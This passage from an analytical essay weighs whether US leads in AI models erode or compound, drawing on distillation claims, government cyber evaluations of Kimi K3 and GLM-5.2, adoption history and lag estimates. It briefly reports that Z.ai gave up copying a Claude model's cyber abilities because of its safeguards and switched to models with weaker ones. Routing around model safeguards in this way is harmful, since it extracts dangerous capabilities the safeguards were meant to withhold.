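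A follower can also combine what it learns from several teacher models, and the American agencies say Moonshot distilled 18. It can then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers that no teacher gave. Copying gets a follower near the frontier cheaply, and its own research might take it further. But the more it relies on its own research, the more its smaller supply of chips matters.

Kimi K3 offers a partial test of this view. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes an evaluation by the British and American governments' AI institutes. They found the model far behind in cyberattacks despite its strong results on general benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi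 K3 did so in none.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's filters had kept advanced attacks out of those answers. The institutes turned off such safeguards when they tested the American models, so they measured abilities that a developer training on the models' answers could hardly have seen. If this explanation is right, Chinese models will be weakest wherever American companies' models refuse to answer.

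The filters may not explain why Kimi K3 trails American models on cyber tasks. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling general reasoning can improve a model's cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about cyber. The gap may also appear on very hard tasks in any subject, even if it doesn't show on easier benchmarks. A better test would compare Kimi K3 with American models on equally hard tasks that the filters don't block.

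### Closing the routes

A leader can try to keep its lead by denying rivals access to its best models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. It also reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company. The safeguards protected Fable, but they also led Z.ai to use models with weaker ones. To keep distillers from switching like this, all the leading companies have to protect their models about equally well.

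Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios' argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as defences improve. It would be more accurate to say that such models may fall behind. A distilled model that loses access to its teacher keeps what it has learned, but it can't learn from the teacher's successor.

Elbaum proposes giving the American military new models months before the public and having the government compensate developers for the lost sales. He argues that because companies release new models every four to six months, the next one would be ready by the time a rival had copied the last. This would give the military a regular head start without widening the gap.

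Holding models back is expensive for companies that make their money selling access to them, but letting competitors copy the models may be expensive too. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told Fortune (2026) that Alibaba's alleged distillation would probably affect Anthropic's listing mainly by raising doubts about Anthropic's future profits.

Secrecy also does not stop employees from leaving or spies from stealing a model that nobody outside the company has used. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI may help developers secure their systems well enough to prevent theft, although it may help attackers just as much. They also concede that the general rule behind this view, that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, could fail. The rule relies on each improvement taking more computing power and data than the last, and AI that improves its own training algorithms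 might escape these diminishing returns.

### Evidence that would count against the view

The view that leads erode would be hard to defend if the lag between the leader and its closest followers kept growing over several generations of models, say from six months to nine and then to fourteen. A longer lag after a single release wouldn't be enough evidence, because the lag jumps whenever the leader releases a model and falls again when a follower does.

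The reason the lag grew would also matter. If it grew while followers could still read the leading companies' research, hire their staff and query their models, these routes would no longer be enough to offset the leader's advantages. If it grew only after the leading companies restricted access, that would support the claim that followers depend on copying, but it would also mean that a leader can stop its lead from eroding.

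If frontier progress sped up sharply, even a constant time lag would count against the view that leads erode, because the same lag would then span many more levels of capability.

Published estimates so far suggest that leads are shrinking. The British institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Those figures exclude models that companies run only internally, where a compounding lead would probably appear first.

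## The view that use matters more than the lead

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate over whether leads compound or erode should focus on how countries use AI models rather than on the gap between the models. In their view, a model adds little to a country's wealth or power until factories, hospitals and armies have reorganised their work around it, which can take decades. A country whose models are six months behind a rival's could still gain more from them if it puts them to use five years sooner.

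Suppose one country's models are 5% more useful to each business than its rival's, but only 25% of its businesses use AI, compared with 35% in the rival country. The rival then gets a third more benefit in total, and the leader's models would have to be 40% more useful to match it. But once nearly every business in both countries uses AI, the 5% is the only difference left, so the argument depends on adoption being slow.

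### Dyes, machine tools and electricity

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against the leading-sector account, in which a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits before anyone else can enter them. According to Wellisz's review for the International Monetary Fund, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Ding argues instead that long-run growth comes from spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries.

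*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) defines a general-purpose technology by three features: it has great room for improvement, it has many different uses across many industries, and most of its benefits depend on changes in other technologies. Screws don't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses them, they are used only to fasten things together.

Ding uses a case from before the First World War to show how the two accounts differ. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, a major new science-based industry, so on the leading-sector account it should have gained the most, but the United States became the foremost industrial power. Ding credits machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American manufacturers spread their use from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. They could do this because technical schools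 trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and industry agreed on common standards for things like screw threads, which mattered more than having the best scientists.

Electricity shows why the benefits take so long. The electric dynamo dates from 1871, but factories drove all their machines from one central steam engine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor, which happened largely in the 1920s in the United States. That was too late to explain the country's rise before the First World War, so Ding relies mostly on machine tools to explain that period.

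Industrial revolutions are rare, so Ding has few cases, and the United States had other advantages, including a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials. The comparison with dyes is imperfect because Germany led in a narrow group of products, while a country with the best AI models leads in the general-purpose technology itself. That country's engineers may learn to use the models sooner because they work close to the people who build them.

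Ding's theory doesn't necessarily favour the follower. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If so, the United States could lose its lead in models and still gain more from AI than China.

### Buying a technology and reorganising an army

Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the theory to war. They expect a general-purpose technology to change armed forces slowly and in many areas, from communications to weapons. It also makes civilian industry more productive, which lets a country build more military equipment. An armed force therefore gains most if it can draw on skilled people, companies and infrastructure in the civilian economy.

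Ding and Dafoe mainly compare Britain and Russia. In 1904, Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat and briefly led in one military use of electricity. But its electrical industry was weak, and its electricity output per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. They conclude that this weakness kept the Russian military from taking full advantage of electricity. To check that Russia wasn't just bad at adopting new weapons, they also look at how well it kept up with Britain in submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology.

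Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that an armed force needs two things to adopt a new technology: the money to buy or build it, and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Rich countries keep their advantage if the main obstacle is money, but if it is reorganisation, a rich and successful military may do worse than a newer one, because it has more habits to give up and more senior officers whose status depends on the old way of fighting.

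Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, as Horowitz recounts in a later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). It was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to project power quickly. Other armies then reorganised to do the same, which suggests that a lead in using technology can erode much as a lead in the technology itself can.

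It is hard to measure in advance how difficult organisational change will be. Horowitz also applied his theory to terrorist groups adopting suicide bombing, and used a group's age to estimate its flexibility. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF objected that size would be a better measure. Horowitz concedes that explanations based on an organisation's culture have a related problem, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried. The theory is little help in judging who will use AI best if it can identify a flexible army only after a war.

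Horowitz and Ding also disagree about what happens to latecomers. Horowitz thought that if commercial companies drove AI development, AI could spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them. If the important military uses needed secret research or very expensive computing, early adopters would keep their advantage for longer. Ding and Dafoe think latecomers may stay behind even when the technology is easy to get, because training a generation of electrical engineers, for example, takes much longer than buying a dynamo.

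### Why a better model may not speed up adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, not unimportant. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, points out that they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, in contrast to the short timeline of *AI 2027*.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop the method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan gives an example in World Bank slides with the same title. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps, and the last stage would be software tailored to each person. A better model speeds up the first stage but may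 do little for the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between making a technology available and getting people to use it well. Their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reports that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and usage of reasoning models rose dramatically soon after, when OpenAI had ChatGPT choose a model automatically. At least some of the delay therefore came from poor product design, which a company can fix quickly.

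Other obstacles last longer. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In law, the gains from AI may cancel out. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides write twice as many arguments, neither client is better off and the judge has more to read.

The two authors expect AI's effects to come slowly even if models improve quickly, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. It can therefore be tested only with evidence about what people and organisations produce with AI, not with benchmark scores.

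### Accidents as a cost of using AI

Wide use of AI also brings accidents, crime and disruption, and a country that handles these badly could lose much of what it gains. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, therefore compares countries by net benefits, the gains from AI minus these harms. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that complex systems with tightly connected parts will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. If AI accidents are bound to recur, countries and companies that recover well could overtake those that won the race to develop AI.

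Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive over time. Suppose two countries start with equal output and AI adds 3% a year to each, but accidents and misuse reduce one's output by 1% a year and the other's by 2%. After 20 years, the more resilient country's output is 22% larger. A one-off lead in models could hardly produce such a difference if rivals erased it within months.

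The gap in this example grows every year, but it would compound only if being ahead also made the country more resilient. For example, the country might be able to afford better backup systems, or its people might be more willing to use AI because they had seen fewer disasters. Both are plausible, but Jackson explores the idea through four scenarios, which can't show how large the effect would be. Resilience also takes money and time to build, and a country that delays useful systems to avoid accidents loses their benefits in the meantime.

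### What American businesses have done so far

The latest Census Bureau figures show that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). At that rate, half of all establishments would use AI in about four years. But businesses have underestimated their future use, and the current share is 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months earlier. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so older figures aren't comparable.

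AI use is very uneven. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth in use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. These figures measure how far AI has spread but not how much work it does, so a café that writes its menus with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its fraud department around AI.

Software is a better test of what using AI achieves, because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

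Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77% of what it was, and the same team can release 30% more. Even a model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%. Beyond a certain point, a company gains more from speeding up its testing and approvals than from switching to a better coding model.

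Counting releases may understate the benefits, since a program that a company writes for its own use might never appear in public, while measuring activity can overstate them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also finds a rise in public coding activity, but cautions that this doesn't establish how much more usable software people produced or whether coding agents caused the rise.

### If AI agents do the work of adoption

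The historical cases may be a poor guide to AI because an AI agent, unlike a dynamo, might be able to redesign the workplace where it is used. When a hospital automates its billing, it needs engineers to connect the new system to old databases, managers to rewrite procedures and trainers to teach the staff. Agents could take over much of this work. A country could then rent agents by the hour instead of relying on the wide pool of engineers that Ding considers so important. The argument for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct rests on a stronger assumption, that advanced AI can automate most or all labour. In that case, people would have hardly any separate adoption work left to do.

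Coding agents have already spread quickly. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) cites studies of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, that put adoption in early 2026 at close to 30% overall and 76% in new projects, which have no old procedures to change. If new companies also adopt AI more readily than old ones, AI could spread through the economy as new firms replace old ones, without the old firms having to reorganise.

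Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system can't remove them. An agent can write a hospital's billing software in an afternoon, but it can't grant itself access to patient records or change the law on who pays when it makes a mistake. The blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a similar argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities, that a technology can speed up its own improvement without speeding up its adoption.

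This reply is convincing for medicine and air traffic control but weaker for software, where a small team can release a product without permission, and for governments, which can suspend their own rules in a crisis. The authors acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to drive its own improvement, which people who expect leads to compound assume it will. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that, but AI companies now use their models for a growing share of their research.

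Even so, faster adoption wouldn't by itself make a small lead important. If the follower has agents that are nearly as good, or can rent the leader's, its businesses will adopt AI faster too. The lead would matter more only if the leader's agents were much better at helping businesses adopt AI and the follower couldn't use them.

The best test is how long a new model takes to raise output outside the software industry, measured over several generations of models. If agents are doing the work of adoption, the delay should shrink from years to months, in established firms as well as new ones, and software releases should start to rise nearly as fast as coding activity. For the lead itself to matter, firms with the newest model would also have to outperform similar firms whose model is six months older. If coding activity keeps rising fast while releases and downloads barely increase, organisations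 are causing the delay, and a better model won't remove it.

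## How far apart the models are

In late 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly two to eight months, counting from public release. The range is wide mainly because evaluators use different tests and count months differently.

### Testing models like students

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, based its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Like the technique that Ho and colleagues used to put many benchmarks on one scale, it estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. It assumes that

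chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which model solved which task. It used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gave five subjects equal weight.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. The older American model closest in score to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

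A single ability score hides how uneven the gap is. These are the results on the nine benchmarks that CAISI used to test DeepSeek V4:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
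| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

The two models are within seven points of each other on six of the nine, and most of the eight-month lag comes from the other three.

Outsiders can't check the results on two of those three tests. CAISI built PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, and hasn't published it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-2 tasks from the public, though a few third parties may have seen them. Under CAISI's weighting, the two tests account for about 30% of the nine-benchmark suite. For these results, outsiders have to rely on CAISI, which is part of the US government and so has a stake in the competition with China.

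CAISI has a reasonable defence. Keeping tasks private stops developers from training on them, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running DeepSeek V4 properly. The widest gap in the table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so secrecy can't fully explain the gaps.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was about level with American models released only two months earlier.

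In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months, although CAISI doesn't give a figure. China's apparent two-month gain on the United States may reflect a difference in the tests used, because the results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 had done worst.

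Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

### The British series on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 cybersecurity tasks that the institute has kept constant so that it can compare new models with old ones. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

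GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, where a model has to work through a whole computer network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute bases its range of four to seven months on those two results. The earlier figure of six to ten months comes from its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

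This is the clearest evidence that the lag has shrunk, but it covers only one subject. The longer end of the range is also less certain, because the institute has few simulated networks and can't always tell whether a stuck model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

GLM-5.2 matched American models from February 2026 on the short tasks. Those models came before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen. If open-weight models take ten months to repeat those jumps, the lag will return to its 2025 level.

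### What the independent indexes show

Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it finds when the American frontier was last level with the best Chinese model so far, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023, the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The newest models in this comparison date from December 2025, so seven months is a historical average, not an estimate of today's gap.

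Epoch AI's comparison, mentioned earlier, found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag grows to six months.

Epoch AI's scores also show how close the American companies are to one another. Among models released between February and April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of the time, scored 152. The "American lead" is the lead of whichever American company is in front, and Muse Spark was closer to Kimi K2.6 than to GPT-5.5 Pro, though all these scores have error margins of several points.

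Chinese developers have released stronger models since then. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 13 points higher than Kimi K2.6 on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The tests in that index change from version to version, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), uses the firm's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Raschka counted back from the day each open-weight model became available to download to the first closed model with the same score or better.

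| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, is the strongest open-weight model on this index. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, came out four weeks later and scored lower. China is about three months ahead of the United States in models that anyone can download.

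A lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. If no other open-weight model overtook it, the lag had reached about 195 days by early November and averaged almost five months over that period. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the lag to 64 days, but by December 3 it had grown to 93. Lags measured on release day therefore understate how far behind the follower is on average.

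News reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing which score they refer to and how fast the frontier was rising on it.

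### A more crowded field

We can learn little about the rest of the field from a gap between two countries or two kinds of model. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looks at the whole field, using ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations on the voting site Arena. The data runs from March 2024 to September 2026 and covers 28 categories. The paper focuses on eight that were available throughout, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

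In one game, developers divide their investment among several abilities to win as many head-to-head comparisons as they can. The gaps between them shrink towards zero, provided that further investment brings smaller and smaller improvements and that developers who are behind improve most where they are furthest behind. People who expect leads to compound would reject the first condition, since they think AI will make further improvements easier to find.

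The researchers tested for something like the second condition in the Arena data. Whenever a developer replaced its top-rated model, they compared the improvement in each category with how far the old model had trailed the best rival:

improvement = usual improvement for that developer and category + effect of that category and quarter + β × gap to the best rival + noise

The estimated catch-up coefficient, β, is 0.48. When a developer is 10 points further behind than usual in mathematics, for example, its next top model tends to gain 4.8 points more there than it otherwise would. The estimate comes from 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its top model, and the coefficient was positive for ten of the developers.

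The equation compares each developer with its own usual position, so the result doesn't mean that followers close half the gap with each new model. Suppose a company normally trails by 40 points and slips to 60. A coefficient of 0.48 predicts an extra 9.6 points of improvement, which moves the company back towards its usual 40 but not necessarily any further. A follower could keep recovering like this for years without ever catching the leader.

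The size of the coefficient is also uncertain. It is 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for those in 2026, and when the researchers split the replacements in half, they got 0.50 and 0.33. Some of the effect could be due to chance. If voters happen to underrate a model, its gap looks too large, and its successor then seems to improve more than it did. The researchers checked this with about 116,000 individual votes and found that chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.1, too little to explain the result. The check covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

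There is more direct evidence that the field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's rating lead shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. Because one company can hold several of the top places, Raman and colleagues also counted the developers with a model within 100 points of the leader, and that number rose 2.4-fold. Under the usual Elo formula, a model 100 points behind the leader wins about 36% of the votes between them.

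The models still have different strengths and weaknesses. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either a relative strength in every quarter or a relative weakness in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were always relatively good at creative writing.

Usage has also spread out on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. The "effective number" of developers measures how evenly its traffic is divided. It is 1 if one developer gets all the traffic and 4 if four developers get a quarter each. Between January 2025 and August 2026, this number rose 2.7-fold, and the equivalent number for models rose 2.4-fold. Customers still preferred strong models, with 70% of the traffic going to those within 150 points of the Arena leader.

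OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use and probably attracts customers who like to switch between models. Software picks the model for some of its traffic. The study could match only 213 of the 408 models to Arena ratings, although these accounted for 71% of the traffic. It also doesn't show that leaderboards caused the crowding. Its biggest limitation for the question of dominance is that it doesn't report the gap between first and second place, so the leader could be pulling away even if the companies behind it are crowded together.

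### Why the estimates disagree

The table shows the main estimates of the lag, and almost all of them compare different things.

| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, spring 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek's own results | About 2 months |
| GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026 | Implied by CAISI | About 6 months |
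| GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber only | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese and US models, average for 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 or 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, November 2026 | Raschka | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

Private tests tend to show larger gaps than public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag at release would be nearly four months rather than two. The post also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often rent an open-weight model from an outside company, and the model scores lower than it should if that company runs it badly. CAISI avoided this problem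 by running the Chinese models on cloud servers it controlled.

The most likely reason for the difference between public and private tests is that developers tune their models to the public ones, which can raise scores without making the models better at the tasks the tests are supposed to represent. All developers have some reason to do this, but those who are behind may have more, because a good score is the quickest way to show that they have caught up. The newsletter Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do, but calls it naive to think that this alone explains their success. The results for DeepSeek V4 fit this view. It was well behind on the private tests, but it would have needed real ability to score 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of actual software problems.

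User votes and tests on hard tasks also measure different things. In July, Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), but it was far behind the leading American models in government tests of cyberattacks. Both results can be right. Most questions people ask a chatbot are easy enough for any good model to answer well, so voters choose between two good answers, and tone or layout may decide the vote. Tone and layout don't help a model pass a test of whether it can break into a network.

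The same problem affects the 2.7% American lead on Arena in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. If the leading model has a rating of 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in a chat, and it is almost no help in predicting which model could finish a week of engineering work.

Developers' own results are the least reliable because developers choose which tests to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for its model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, which chose its own tests, ranked Kimi K3 third, behind both.

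The private and harder tests deserve more weight in judging the balance between the two countries, because the tasks that might decide a military or commercial contest are unlikely to resemble a published exam. Those tests suggest a lag of around six months for most of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened the lag, but the only evidence so far is a single index.

### Models that companies haven't released

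All these lags count from the day a model became available. What matters for a race between developers is when each one first had the ability, which may be months earlier:

true lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If an American company waits four months to release a new model and a Chinese company waits one month to release a comparable one, a public lag of three months means a true lag of six. If both wait equally long, the public and true lags are the same.

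Companies don't routinely publish these delays, so outsiders can't put numbers into the equation. The American delay is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate may be too low. A Chinese company trying to prove that it has caught up has good reason to release a model quickly. Moonshot, for instance, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

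CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 give some idea of how far ahead a restricted model can be, because they include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available. On ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, scored 41%. But the two were nearly level on PortBench, at 80% and 78%, and GPT-5.5 was ahead on CTF-Archive-Diamond and on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

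In this case the public was well behind in one dangerous skill and about level in most others. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and let some outsiders use it. A model that a company uses only for its own research could be further ahead.

### How to tell whether the lag is growing

Measurements disagree even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, while the British institute's figure for cyber tasks fell. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground, but CAISI itself wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

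A better measurement would test every leading developer's best model on the same private tasks, with the same computing budget, as soon as the model finished training and whether or not the company planned to release it. Many of the tasks would have to be too hard for any current model, or the test would stop distinguishing between the best models within a year. The British task set is the closest available, but only eight of its 70 tasks are at expert level, and 43 are at novice or apprentice level.

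The evaluators would also need to average the lag over every day of the year. One release can cut it from more than six months to two, so comparing two dates could show almost any trend. They would have to report the gap in points as well as months, since the lag can stay constant while the gap in ability grows.

The hardest part is getting access to the models. Anthropic let CAISI test Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards turned off, so American companies can evidently give evaluators access to restricted models. Chinese companies have little reason to show an American agency what they haven't released. The true lag depends on how long both the leader and the follower hold their models back, and without Chinese companies' cooperation, evaluators could learn this only for the leader.

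## Why different measures show the gap closing or widening

Two people could correctly test the same pair of models and still disagree about whether the gap between the models is closing. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few failures as possible. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent has a reasonable chance of finishing. The first engineer will eventually find a cheap model about as good as the best one, because no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time. Since jobs have no maximum length, the second may always have a reason to pay for the best model.

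### A fixed budget and a growing one

Fogelson and his co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) extend an argument from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). The argument compares two developers who start level. The follower spends the same amount on training every year ($1,000 in the main case), while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

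The leader and the follower both benefit from progress that neither has to pay for. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms make each computation 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective compute (computing power used in training, multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows almost fourfold a year on a flat budget, while the leader's grows about 14-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues compare the two developers' models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as a power of effective compute, C:

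loss = A × C^−α + L₀

L₀ is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. L₀ is the same for both developers and cancels out:

loss gap = A × (follower's C)^−α − A × (leader's C)^−α

The gap starts at zero and widens as the leader pulls ahead. But both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows, so the difference between them has to shrink in the end too. The leader removes most of its avoidable loss early and has little left to gain, while the follower is still improving. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a factor of b, the gap is widest after

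years to peak = ln(ln b ÷ ln a) ÷ (α × ln(b ÷ a))

### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues ask which other measures behave like this. They consider any measure P that changes smoothly with compute and never gets worse as compute increases. They call it meek if the gap between leader and follower disappears in the long run, whatever the two growth rates and the starting level C₀:

P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t grows, for all b > a > 1

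Any other such measure is "mighty", even if the gap on it settles at a constant size instead of growing.

They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A score that keeps rising toward a limit has to level off. Both developers' compute grows without end, so their scores level off at the same value, although the leader reaches that level first.

A measure without an upper limit can be of either kind, and the boundary is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. After t years, the leader's compute has grown by a factor of bᵗ and the follower's by aᵗ. Taking logarithms turns these into t × ln b and t × ln a. The difference between those two numbers keeps growing, but one is always the same multiple of the other. A second logarithm turns that fixed multiple into a fixed difference. So if a measure rises in step with log log C, the gap settles at a constant. If it rises more slowly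 than that, the gap disappears. (The proof also requires the measure's growth relative to log log C to settle into a steady pattern, without speeding up and slowing down forever.)

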